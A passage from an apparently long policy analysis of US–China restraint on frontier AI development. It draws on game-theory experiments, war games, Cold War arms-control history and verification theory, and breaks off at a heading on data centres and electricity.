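The first two rows support the theory. Experienced players cooperate about three times as often when the threat of retaliation is strong enough to sustain cooperation. But even then only about half cooperate, so meeting the grim-trigger condition (that players care enough about later rounds) does not guarantee restraint.

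The third row covers games in which cooperating can be worthwhile even when a player has considerable doubt about the partner. Cooperation in these games is risk dominant, which means that the grim trigger does at least as well on average as constant defection against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. When cooperation is an equilibrium but is not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in one-shot games.

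Dal Bó and Fréchette also use a finer measure, which is how confident a player must be that the partner is following the grim trigger before cooperation becomes worthwhile. The required confidence depends heavily on the loss from being exploited, R − S, which isn't part of the grim-trigger condition. Three of the 32 combinations had the same 7/8 chance of another round. In one of them, a player needed only about 5% confidence, and 86% of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game. In the other two, players needed about 29% and 35% confidence, and only around a third cooperated. All three games passed the risk-dominance test, so people seem to need a large margin of safety before they will risk cooperating.

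#### What this implies for two governments

With the yearly payoffs used earlier (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6) and a discount factor of 0.9, the same formula implies that a government would need only 3% confidence that its rival would hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. If governments behaved like the players in these experiments, most would hold back.

However, no player in these experiments could win permanently. Suppose that a year of advancing alone has a 50% chance of bringing a permanent decisive lead, after which the winner gets T every year and the loser gets S. The threat of a race still deters a breach, but the confidence needed rises from 3% to 43%. If the chance of a decisive lead is 60%, the confidence needed rises to 74%. Cooperation in the laboratory was already uncommon when the required confidence was much lower than that. So the possibility of a decisive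 lead could prevent restraint even when restraint is an equilibrium in the models.

Experience also affects cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated, for one set of payoffs, how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game, given the chance of another round and the number of games they had already played.

| Game | 10.5% chance of another round | 89.5% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
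| 1st | 49% | 62% |
| 7th | 30% | 69% |
| 15th | 20% | 81% |

In their first game, people hardly respond to the prospect of future dealings. They learn how much future dealings matter by playing the whole game repeatedly with different partners, which the United States and China can't do. The first row is therefore probably the better guide to their behaviour, although governments have staff who can think the problem through in advance.

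Players also carry expectations from one partner to the next. Players whose last partner began by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, even though they were usually playing someone different.

#### Why people cooperate

People in laboratory experiments do not seem to cooperate mainly out of kindness. If they did, the results would be a poor guide to how rival governments behave. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, risk aversion or any other personal trait systematically affects cooperation when cooperation is an equilibrium. In one survey of players' motives, most said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run.

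An experiment by Reuben and Suetens (2012), which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, tested this more directly. Players could choose one move to apply if the current round was the last and another if it was not. They cooperated more when the game might continue, and few cooperated in a last round even if they knew the other player had. This fits the models well, because it suggests that people cooperate largely to influence what the other player does later.

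People also use strategies close to those in the models. In 15 of 17 sets of results, most players used constant defection, the grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

### When each side can respond at once

Players in the experiments above could respond only once a round. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players respond almost immediately. Pairs of undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played for 60 seconds at a time. In the continuous version, which had 38 participants, each player saw the other's current choice on the screen and could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment. Earnings built up second by second.

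Other groups played for the same 60 seconds with the same payoffs but had fewer chances to respond. In the eight-step version, players saw what their partner had done only at the end of each step. In the one-shot version, they saw it only at the end of the minute. The table shows the share of time that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation in the last 20 of 32 games. Mutual cooperation always paid 10, and cooperating alone paid 0.

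| T (advancing alone) | R (both race) | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In the eight-step game, cooperation disappears when mutual defection yields 8 instead of 4, because the threat of it is then weak. In continuous play the payoffs hardly matter, because a player who defects gets the temptation payoff, T, only until the other player responds. The median response took about 0.6 seconds, or 1% of the game.

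Quick responses also helped pairs to start cooperating. The computer chose each player's opening move at random, so three-quarters of games began with at least one player defecting. Of these pairs, 95% reached mutual cooperation at some point, and the median pair took only 2.9 seconds. A player could offer to cooperate and withdraw the offer almost at once if the other didn't follow, so each attempt risked only a fraction of a cent. This is encouraging for two countries that are already racing, but a government would risk much more if it paused a large training run for a month to see whether its rival would follow.

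When a player broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the pair resumed it in 85% of cases. Usually the defector resumed cooperating first and the other player followed.

#### A known end

In the continuous version of Friedman and Oprea's experiment, the typical pair cooperated until two or three seconds before the end. Everyone in the experiment knew when the game would end, so in theory they should never have cooperated. In earlier experiments with ten rounds, cooperation began to break down around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

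Friedman and Oprea explain this by supposing that players will accept a small loss compared with their best possible strategy. If the other side can respond quickly, waiting too long to defect costs very little, while defecting much too early gives up a long period of cooperation. They combine this idea with some simplifying assumptions to predict the share of the game that the median pair spends cooperating:

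share = 1 − √2 × τ × (T − S) / (C − R)

Here τ is the response lag as a fraction of the whole game. Further sessions tested the formula with between two and 60 steps a minute. Cooperation stayed low with two or four steps and came close to the continuous level with 60. In between, it rose almost linearly as the lag shrank, much as the formula predicts.

Suppose a pause is meant to last 36 months, both countries expect to race afterward, and the yearly payoffs are those used above. If each country needed three months to notice and answer a breach, the formula predicts that the pause would last about 29 months. With a six-month lag, it would last about 21 months. With a one-year lag, the underlying theory predicts no cooperation.

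These numbers apply a formula tested on one-minute games to governments, and they assume that a breach brings no lasting advantage, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But it is probably also true for governments that a fixed end date does less damage when each side can respond quickly. The lag matters as a share of the agreement's length, so a six-month lag would be a much smaller problem in a ten-year agreement than in a one-year one.

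Friedman and Oprea mention a real case with much larger stakes. In the early 1990s, American airlines began to use a computer system that let them change their prices quickly and watch their rivals' prices. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. Like the cartels in Green and Porter's model, however, the airlines could return to their earlier high prices after a price war.

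### When players see the wrong thing

Monitoring in these experiments was perfect, unlike monitoring between governments. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three kinds of monitoring in an experiment with 206 participants at New York University. The payoffs were the same on average in all three, and each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another.

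Under perfect monitoring, players saw what their partner had done. In the other two versions, each received a report of the partner's action that was wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw both reports, so each knew what the other had been told. Under private monitoring, each saw only their own report. Public monitoring resembles a joint inspectorate whose findings go to both governments, and private monitoring resembles two intelligence agencies that each report only to their own government.

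| Cooperation in the last four games | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| All rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

People cooperated as often under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring, although theory suggests that private monitoring should make cooperation much harder, because neither player knows whether the other has just seen a false alarm. They did best under public monitoring, where the reports were unreliable but shared. Its advantage over private monitoring was statistically significant in the first round but not over all rounds, so this is only modest evidence that two governments should share their findings.

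Cooperation was higher with some errors than with none, but this may not hold in other settings. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an earlier experiment, with a different kind of signal, in which cooperation fell as the noise increased. It is safer to conclude that a moderate rate of error doesn't destroy cooperation.

#### Letting the first offence pass

People adapted to the errors by becoming more lenient. The most common cooperative strategies punished the first defection under perfect monitoring but tolerated a single bad report under both kinds of imperfect monitoring. If both players had used the grim trigger with public reports that were wrong 10% of the time, a false alarm would soon have ended cooperation in most games. Aoyagi and colleagues calculated that these players would have kept only 37% of the gain from constant cooperation.

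This response is sensible, especially when reports are private. A player who sees one bad report about a partner they believe is cooperating should suspect an error. The partner doesn't know about the report, so punishment would look like an unprovoked breach and invite retaliation.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, found the same tolerance in a larger experiment, with 384 participants at Harvard. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main version, the computer reversed each player's intended move one time in eight, and the partner saw the actual move but not the intention. Such an error is closer to an accident, such as a company breaking an agreement against its government's wishes, than to a misreading of the other side's move.

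Players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time when cooperation was an equilibrium, and 32% of the time when it wasn't. After a partner's first defection, they kept cooperating 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many used tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only after two defections in a row, or a version of the grim trigger that waits for two or three defections. These lenient strategies were among the most successful, and constant defection earned little when most partners were willing to cooperate. According to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

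Frequent errors reduced cooperation. With the most favourable payoffs, players cooperated 78% of the time when there were no errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight.

Leniency would be riskier for governments than for laboratory players. With the yearly payoffs used above, a country that breached every second year against a rival playing tit-for-two-tats would average about 2.85 instead of 2.5, without ever being punished. In the laboratory, a player who overlooks a defection loses a few cents and starts the next round on equal terms, whereas a government might fall behind permanently. Leniency is therefore better suited to agreements in which one breach matters little, such as common tests, than to a full pause.

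Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama (2013) in which players responded more strongly to more reliable reports, the opposite of what one standard theory of private monitoring predicts. If officials behave like these players, more accurate inspections would deter cheating both by catching more breaches and by making governments readier to act on the findings.

#### Forgiveness and groups

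Dal Bó and Fréchette also describe an experiment in which Embrey and colleagues (2013) tested whether the prospect of forgiveness weakens the threat of punishment. Participants worked in pairs on a joint project, chose how much effort to make, and saw only whether the project succeeded. They could send each other structured but non-binding proposals.

If players can choose a medium level of effort and expect to renegotiate their way out of harsh punishments, the threat of punishment can in theory sustain no more than medium effort. But players rarely chose medium effort when Embrey and colleagues offered it. The prospect of forgiveness seems to have limited cooperation less than the theory predicts, though players did favour shorter punishments in the games where it predicted them.

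Cooperation is much more fragile in groups. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), players in groups of 6 or 14 were paired at random within their group each round and could not see what happened in other pairs. They failed to sustain cooperation, although it was possible in theory, while players in fixed pairs succeeded. This supports the view that two governments have a better chance of sustaining restraint than a dozen developers who each see only part of what the others do. The comparison is not exact, because a large developer can follow a particular rival over time and these players could not.

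### War games

Laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes the AI race difficult. Participants typically earned between $15 and $50, each round was like the last, and nobody could gain a lasting advantage. War games include some of what is missing, since a breakthrough can change the rules halfway through and one side can win. Players take the roles of governments or companies in an invented crisis, and the organisers decide what follows from their choices.

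The best-known war game about AI races is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play rival governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In 2024 its facilitators reported on 43 games. Players often negotiated international agreements, but doubts about whether the agreements would hold came up repeatedly. This loosely fits the laboratory results, since in both settings people look for ways to cooperate but fear being exploited.

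The facilitators based their account on their experience of running the games, so it is better evidence of the problems players meet than of how often restraint would succeed. Organisers also have to decide how fast AI advances, how likely an accident is and whether a lead is decisive, and the models differ on all three. If agreements collapse in a game whose rules make a small lead decisive, we learn how people behave when they believe in such a lead, but not whether the belief is true.

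War games would be more informative if organisers ran the same crisis many times and changed only one feature, as laboratory researchers do. For example, half the groups might learn of a breach after one month and the other half after a year. Even a few dozen runs could show whether experienced officials respond to the delay as strongly as the students in Santa Cruz did.

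## When rivals held back before: the historical record

The students in Santa Cruz risked a few dollars. American and Soviet leaders faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons, and they sometimes held back even though neither side trusted the other. The United States and China also have some history of restraint. The five cases below differ mainly in how much each side could see of what the other was doing and how much either could have gained by cheating.

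### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and people around the world began to fear the fallout. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same. All three hurried through more tests that autumn and then stopped, without a treaty, while their diplomats began to negotiate a permanent ban.

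Large explosions were easy to detect from abroad, but small underground ones were not. Scientists from both blocs had agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, but nobody built it. Diplomats also quarrelled over how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. By 1963 Washington had lowered its demand from 20 visits a year to perhaps five or six, while Moscow would accept no more than three.

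The moratorium lasted nearly three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion troubled the talks throughout. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the moratorium was delaying weapons development, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and Khrushchev faced similar pressure from his military. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union openly resumed testing.

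The tests were no secret, but the Soviets had prepared for them secretly. In the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official estimates that they had been arranging the tests since the spring of 1961 and designing weapons for them since 1958. The United States learned of the breach at once and answered with underground tests within weeks, but it took until the following spring, more than half a year, to match the Soviets with tests in the atmosphere. An AI pause would have the same weakness if a country could keep building data centres and developing new training methods until the day it chose to restart.

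The two sides then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, but in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. This episode looks more like one of Green and Porter's temporary price wars than a grim trigger, in which cooperation never resumes. The treaty left out underground tests, which would have required inspections to ban, and they became routine.

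Some of these underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which raised the question of whether they violated the treaty. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the two governments had an understanding that spared both of them public criticism. They let small offences pass, as the more successful players in the laboratory did, but the leaks gave neither side a military advantage.

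### Missiles and missile defences, 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One was a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one, so neither could hope to strike first and block the retaliation.

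Each side checked the other's compliance by national technical means, mostly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Missile silos were easy to spot because they are large, fixed and slow to build. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the launcher freeze did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers was frozen.

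The launcher freeze expired in 1977, but both governments continued to observe it. They then largely kept to a successor treaty that never came into force, until the United States exceeded that treaty's limits in 1986. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. The United States left it in 2002, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers.

The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty once. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later tore the radar down. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, complains that Washington is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process (NIPP 2026). The Krasnoyarsk case partly supports this, since America stayed in the treaty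 throughout. The delay did little harm because the radar never came into operation, but waiting six years to act on a secret AI project would be much more dangerous.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limits without sharing a purpose. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration negotiated the ABM Treaty partly to reduce arms, partly to make war less likely and partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. The launcher freeze was unequal, allowing the Soviet Union more missiles while the United States was ahead in putting several warheads on each. A deal between two unequal AI powers might need similar compensation, as the models of a single choice suggested.

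### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. They may keep such agents for vaccines, research and other peaceful purposes, so whether the ban covers a laboratory's work depends on the purpose of that work. The convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

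President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year but could not prove them.

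Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Detection had taken about 15 years, even though much of the programme's workforce must have known or guessed what it was doing. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. An unverified promise therefore neither restrained the Soviet Union nor persuaded it that America was holding back.

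The Soviet breach did not bring a decisive lead. America could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it lost little by complying while the Soviet Union cheated, and S was not far below R. A government that expected a hidden AI project to overwhelm its defences would have much more to lose from holding back alone.

The convention remains in force. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence work.

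### Nuclear testing since 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force. It requires ratification by 44 specific countries. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* reports that America's last acknowledged explosive test was in 1992 and China's was in 1996, and that each country has a self-imposed moratorium. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that there have been more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades.

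More than 300 monitoring stations around the world, some of them in China, check for the sounds and airborne traces of nuclear explosions. KION reported that they detected all six of North Korea's declared tests and can detect any explosion of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A country can hide a larger test by muffling the explosion in an underground cavity, a technique called "decoupling".

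The arrangement came under strain in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear tests, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reported that experts expected other countries to test too if America resumed, and to use those tests to catch up. America has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so mutual restraint preserves a large American advantage in test data.

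In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, accused China of conducting a decoupled nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (NPR, *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*, 2026). China denies the accusation. The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, at first said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later it reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, that were far too weak for the network to identify (CTBTO, 2026).

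Washington then released more of its intelligence, including a signal from a seismic station in Kazakhstan (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). But as of mid-February, no other government had confirmed the charge (PISM, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether China cheated. If it did, the United States took more than five years to say so publicly.

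By autumn 2026, the suspected breach had led to a search for better monitoring, and neither country had openly resumed explosive testing. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled test. The United States was also talking privately with China about placing radiation and seismic sensors to check for small tests, according to Kommersant's *WSJ: США ведут тайные переговоры с Китаем*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

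This is the most encouraging of the five cases. Two rivals have apparently gone 30 years without a large nuclear test, with no treaty in force and no right to inspect each other, although the pause favours the side that is ahead. But they have given up fairly little, because laboratories can maintain warheads with computer simulations and experiments too small to start a nuclear chain reaction, and China has rapidly enlarged its arsenal without openly testing. Secret small tests might improve a warhead, but they would not let either country disarm the other.

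### The pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The pledge did not cover spying on governments or armed forces. There were no inspections, but hacked companies could hire security firms, which could often trace an attack to a known group. The pledge was also backed by the threat of sanctions, which American officials had been preparing against Chinese companies shortly before the summit.

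The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by the 72 groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. Most of this fall came before the pledge. It had begun by mid-2014, around the time American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who took private work. FireEye found that the remaining attacks were more focused, and the count may have fallen partly because hackers had become harder to detect.

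In early 2018 American intelligence agencies still judged Chinese hacking to be well below its level before the pledge. That November a senior National Security Agency official said China was well outside the agreement, and in December American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies. China has always denied breaking the pledge. By the American account, restraint lasted two or three years and eroded as the two countries entered a trade war.

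It is hard to tell how much the pledge achieved because it came during a decline that already had other causes. The case is still relevant to AI because the victims did much of the monitoring. If rivals made a similar promise not to distil each other's models, the companies serving those models could detect some violations without an inspector entering anyone's data centre.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

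None of the five arrangements gave either side a right to inspect the other. A government may refuse inspections to hide its weakness, even if it doesn't mean to cheat. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that if he had let in inspectors, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections. In their theory, states refuse inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

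In their model, one state may secretly arm and a rival watches it. Each period, a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. V is what success is worth to the cheat, compared with being caught and punished. G is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race, which the rival can use to reward compliance. (The paper uses other letters for V and G.) If the rival relies on its own intelligence, a deal can hold when

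δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλV − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward a cheating state would lose if discovered, multiplied by the chance that its effort is discovered. In the model, a successful effort is always discovered, because the state reveals its new strength to use it in bargaining.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, k is 0.1, V is 8 and G is 2. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success each period, the rival must have at least a 27% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 68%, so weapons that a state can acquire quickly need much closer watching.

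A state that can't tell from outside whether its rival is complying needs inspections. But the inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or use what it has learned to race, than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is still safe for the state being inspected.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because enough inspectors would catch any breach at once. That is too optimistic for a mutual AI pause, because a country that learned of a breach immediately would still have to restart its own halted projects. In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only one side gives up arming, and each period is short enough for the other to respond in time. They report similar results when both sides can arm.

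#### The cases behind the theory

Their most striking case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that he had no weapons, the inspectors would have had to search his palaces and question the security service that had hidden the programmes and also protected his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

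Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could track ships that took years to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed military stores so low that France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

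The 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the problem. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides settled for much narrower access. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

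The cases are good evidence that fear of exposure is real and often decisive, but they are less useful for judging how often it is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how far fear of exposure caused those races. In the test-ban talks, fear of exposure wasn't the only obstacle, because generals on both sides also wanted to test.

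### Technologies woven into civilian life

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses and not others. It covers 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in modern times, some in more than one period. It considers how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. A rival has to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look reveals more sensitive information when the technology is in wide use.

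| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | Warships, aircraft, tanks. Some agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel, chemical weapons. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites. Almost no agreements. |

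Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which worked badly, as the Soviet programme shows. Satellites moved into the dead zone over time. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, confident that they could recognise each other's satellites. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and both armed forces relied on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

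Nuclear technology shows that civilian uses need not prevent inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check what it is making. But such plants are few, expensive and separate from the rest of the economy, so an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's army or its other industries.

The two papers disagree about why talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 while SALT I succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with similar rockets from similar pads. A few years later its missiles were in silos, which were clearly distinct from space launch sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to limit by changing how companies build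 and run it, for example by separating data centres that train models from those that serve customers.

### How the two arguments apply to AI

Vaynman and Volpe put AI firmly in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI except in its code, and they expect armies and companies to use AI so widely that rival states will not let each other examine it. They conclude that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable challenges.

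This is a convincing forecast about limits on military uses, but restraint on frontier AI would limit development whatever its purpose. A monitor enforcing a cap on the size of training runs would need to know only whether a run was too large, not whether the model was for military or civilian use. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have been easier to verify than a ban on tanks but very damaging to their economies. A full pause in AI would also be easier to verify than a ban on military uses, with a similar economic drawback.

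Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that improve weapons but aren't weapons themselves, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states had little to gain from agreeing to limit them. Much of AI is this kind of technology, so their data don't test the forecast directly. Although people use AI almost everywhere, they build frontier systems in relatively few places. In that respect frontier training is closer to uranium enrichment than to drones, at least while it needs huge data centres.

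The problem Coe and Vaynman describe may be worse for AI than for missiles. An inspector can't take a missile away, but one with access to a trained model might be able to copy it. Even a short description of a new training method could save a rival months of work. In Gan's model, the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader, so careless inspections of American laboratories could cause the catch-up that monitors were supposed to prevent.

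China has different reasons to fear inspections. Inspectors who counted its chips would find smuggled ones, and the United States could use that information to close the smuggling routes. The inspectors would also learn where the most important data centres are and how they are protected, which matters if either side is considering sabotage. Like Saddam, China might refuse inspections while keeping its word, and the United States might take the refusal as proof of cheating.

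The two governments would also have to watch each other closely, because a secret project might succeed within months (a large λ) and success could be worth a great deal (a large V). G could also be large if a race risks catastrophe, which would make a deal easier to sustain, but only if both governments believe in the risk.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that ease the problem. A third party could inspect and report only whether a country was complying, if both sides trusted it not to leak. Better sensors could reduce the need for inspections. Open societies are also easier to watch from outside. This helps China watch the United States more than the reverse, because American companies announce many of their data centres and journalists report on them, while China reveals much less. A similar difference in openness led the United States to press for inspections during the Cold War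 and the Soviet Union to resist them.

### How much the past can tell us

The historical record makes arms control look more promising than it should, because governments reached agreements where it was easiest, on battleships, silos and explosions that shake the ground. AI is harder to watch, so the long life of those agreements is a poor guide to its prospects for restraint. The record should also include the failed talks of 1964 and those on anti-satellite weapons.

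The limits were also easy to define, because both governments could count silos. AI capability has no agreed unit, and the measures of the American lead reported earlier disagree even about public models. Negotiators would have to limit something they can count, such as chips or the computing power used in a training run, and hope that it stays closely tied to the capabilities they fear. When negotiators limited launchers in 1972, the competition moved to warheads. A cap on training compute would push developers towards better algorithms, which are harder to see.

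Many past agreements covered weapons that both sides already had. Leaders knew roughly what a missile could do and what they would lose by having fewer. Restraint on frontier AI means giving up systems that nobody has built, and advisers may disagree about whether those systems would cure every disease or destroy the country. The ABM Treaty and the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit are partial exceptions, because they restricted weapons that were still immature or that nobody had deployed. But in both cases, each side expected to notice a violation before it mattered much.

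Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers also used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, a motive that had little to do with trust. Kennedy hoped that the test ban would isolate China and discourage other countries from building bombs. America and China might likewise agree to keep the most dangerous AI systems away from everyone else, but such an agreement wouldn't necessarily slow either country's own AI development.

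Restraint can still work without strict verification. The halt in nuclear testing has lasted far longer than many signed treaties, although the treaty meant to secure it has never come into force. Even the 1958 moratorium stopped American, Soviet and British tests for almost three years. Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should limit behaviour rather than capabilities. The pledge on hacking did this, and it may have helped reduce theft for a time.

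The reply is strongest for milder commitments, such as common tests, incident warnings and promises not to use AI in certain attacks, because a single breach of these matters less. But as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, when limits on behaviour are broken, the other side can respond only after the damage is done. Unverified restraint has lasted where a cheat could gain little before others noticed, or where its rival had other protection, as America had against Soviet biological weapons. A full pause in frontier AI would have neither safeguard if a secret advance could be decisive, so its prospects depend much more on what each country can see of the other's chips and data centres.

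## What each country could see: technical studies of verification

Verifying a pause or a compute cap would mean confirming that a rival's declared data centres are doing only what the agreement allows, and searching for data centres and chips that the rival has not declared. Checking declared sites is mostly an engineering problem, because inspectors know where to go and can bring equipment. Searching for undeclared ones is closer to espionage, and no search can prove that there is nothing left to find. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists this among the main challenges, along with the trade-off between transparency and security, but says that verification may still be workable.

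Early work borrowed from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023) studied nuclear verification for lessons about AI treaties. According to Gan, the study stressed quick detection and the need to update rules as technology changes.

Later studies have concentrated on compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to verify, mainly because developers can't build frontier systems without it. Governments could control where AI chips go, or have manufacturers modify them to help with monitoring.

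### Data centres and electricity

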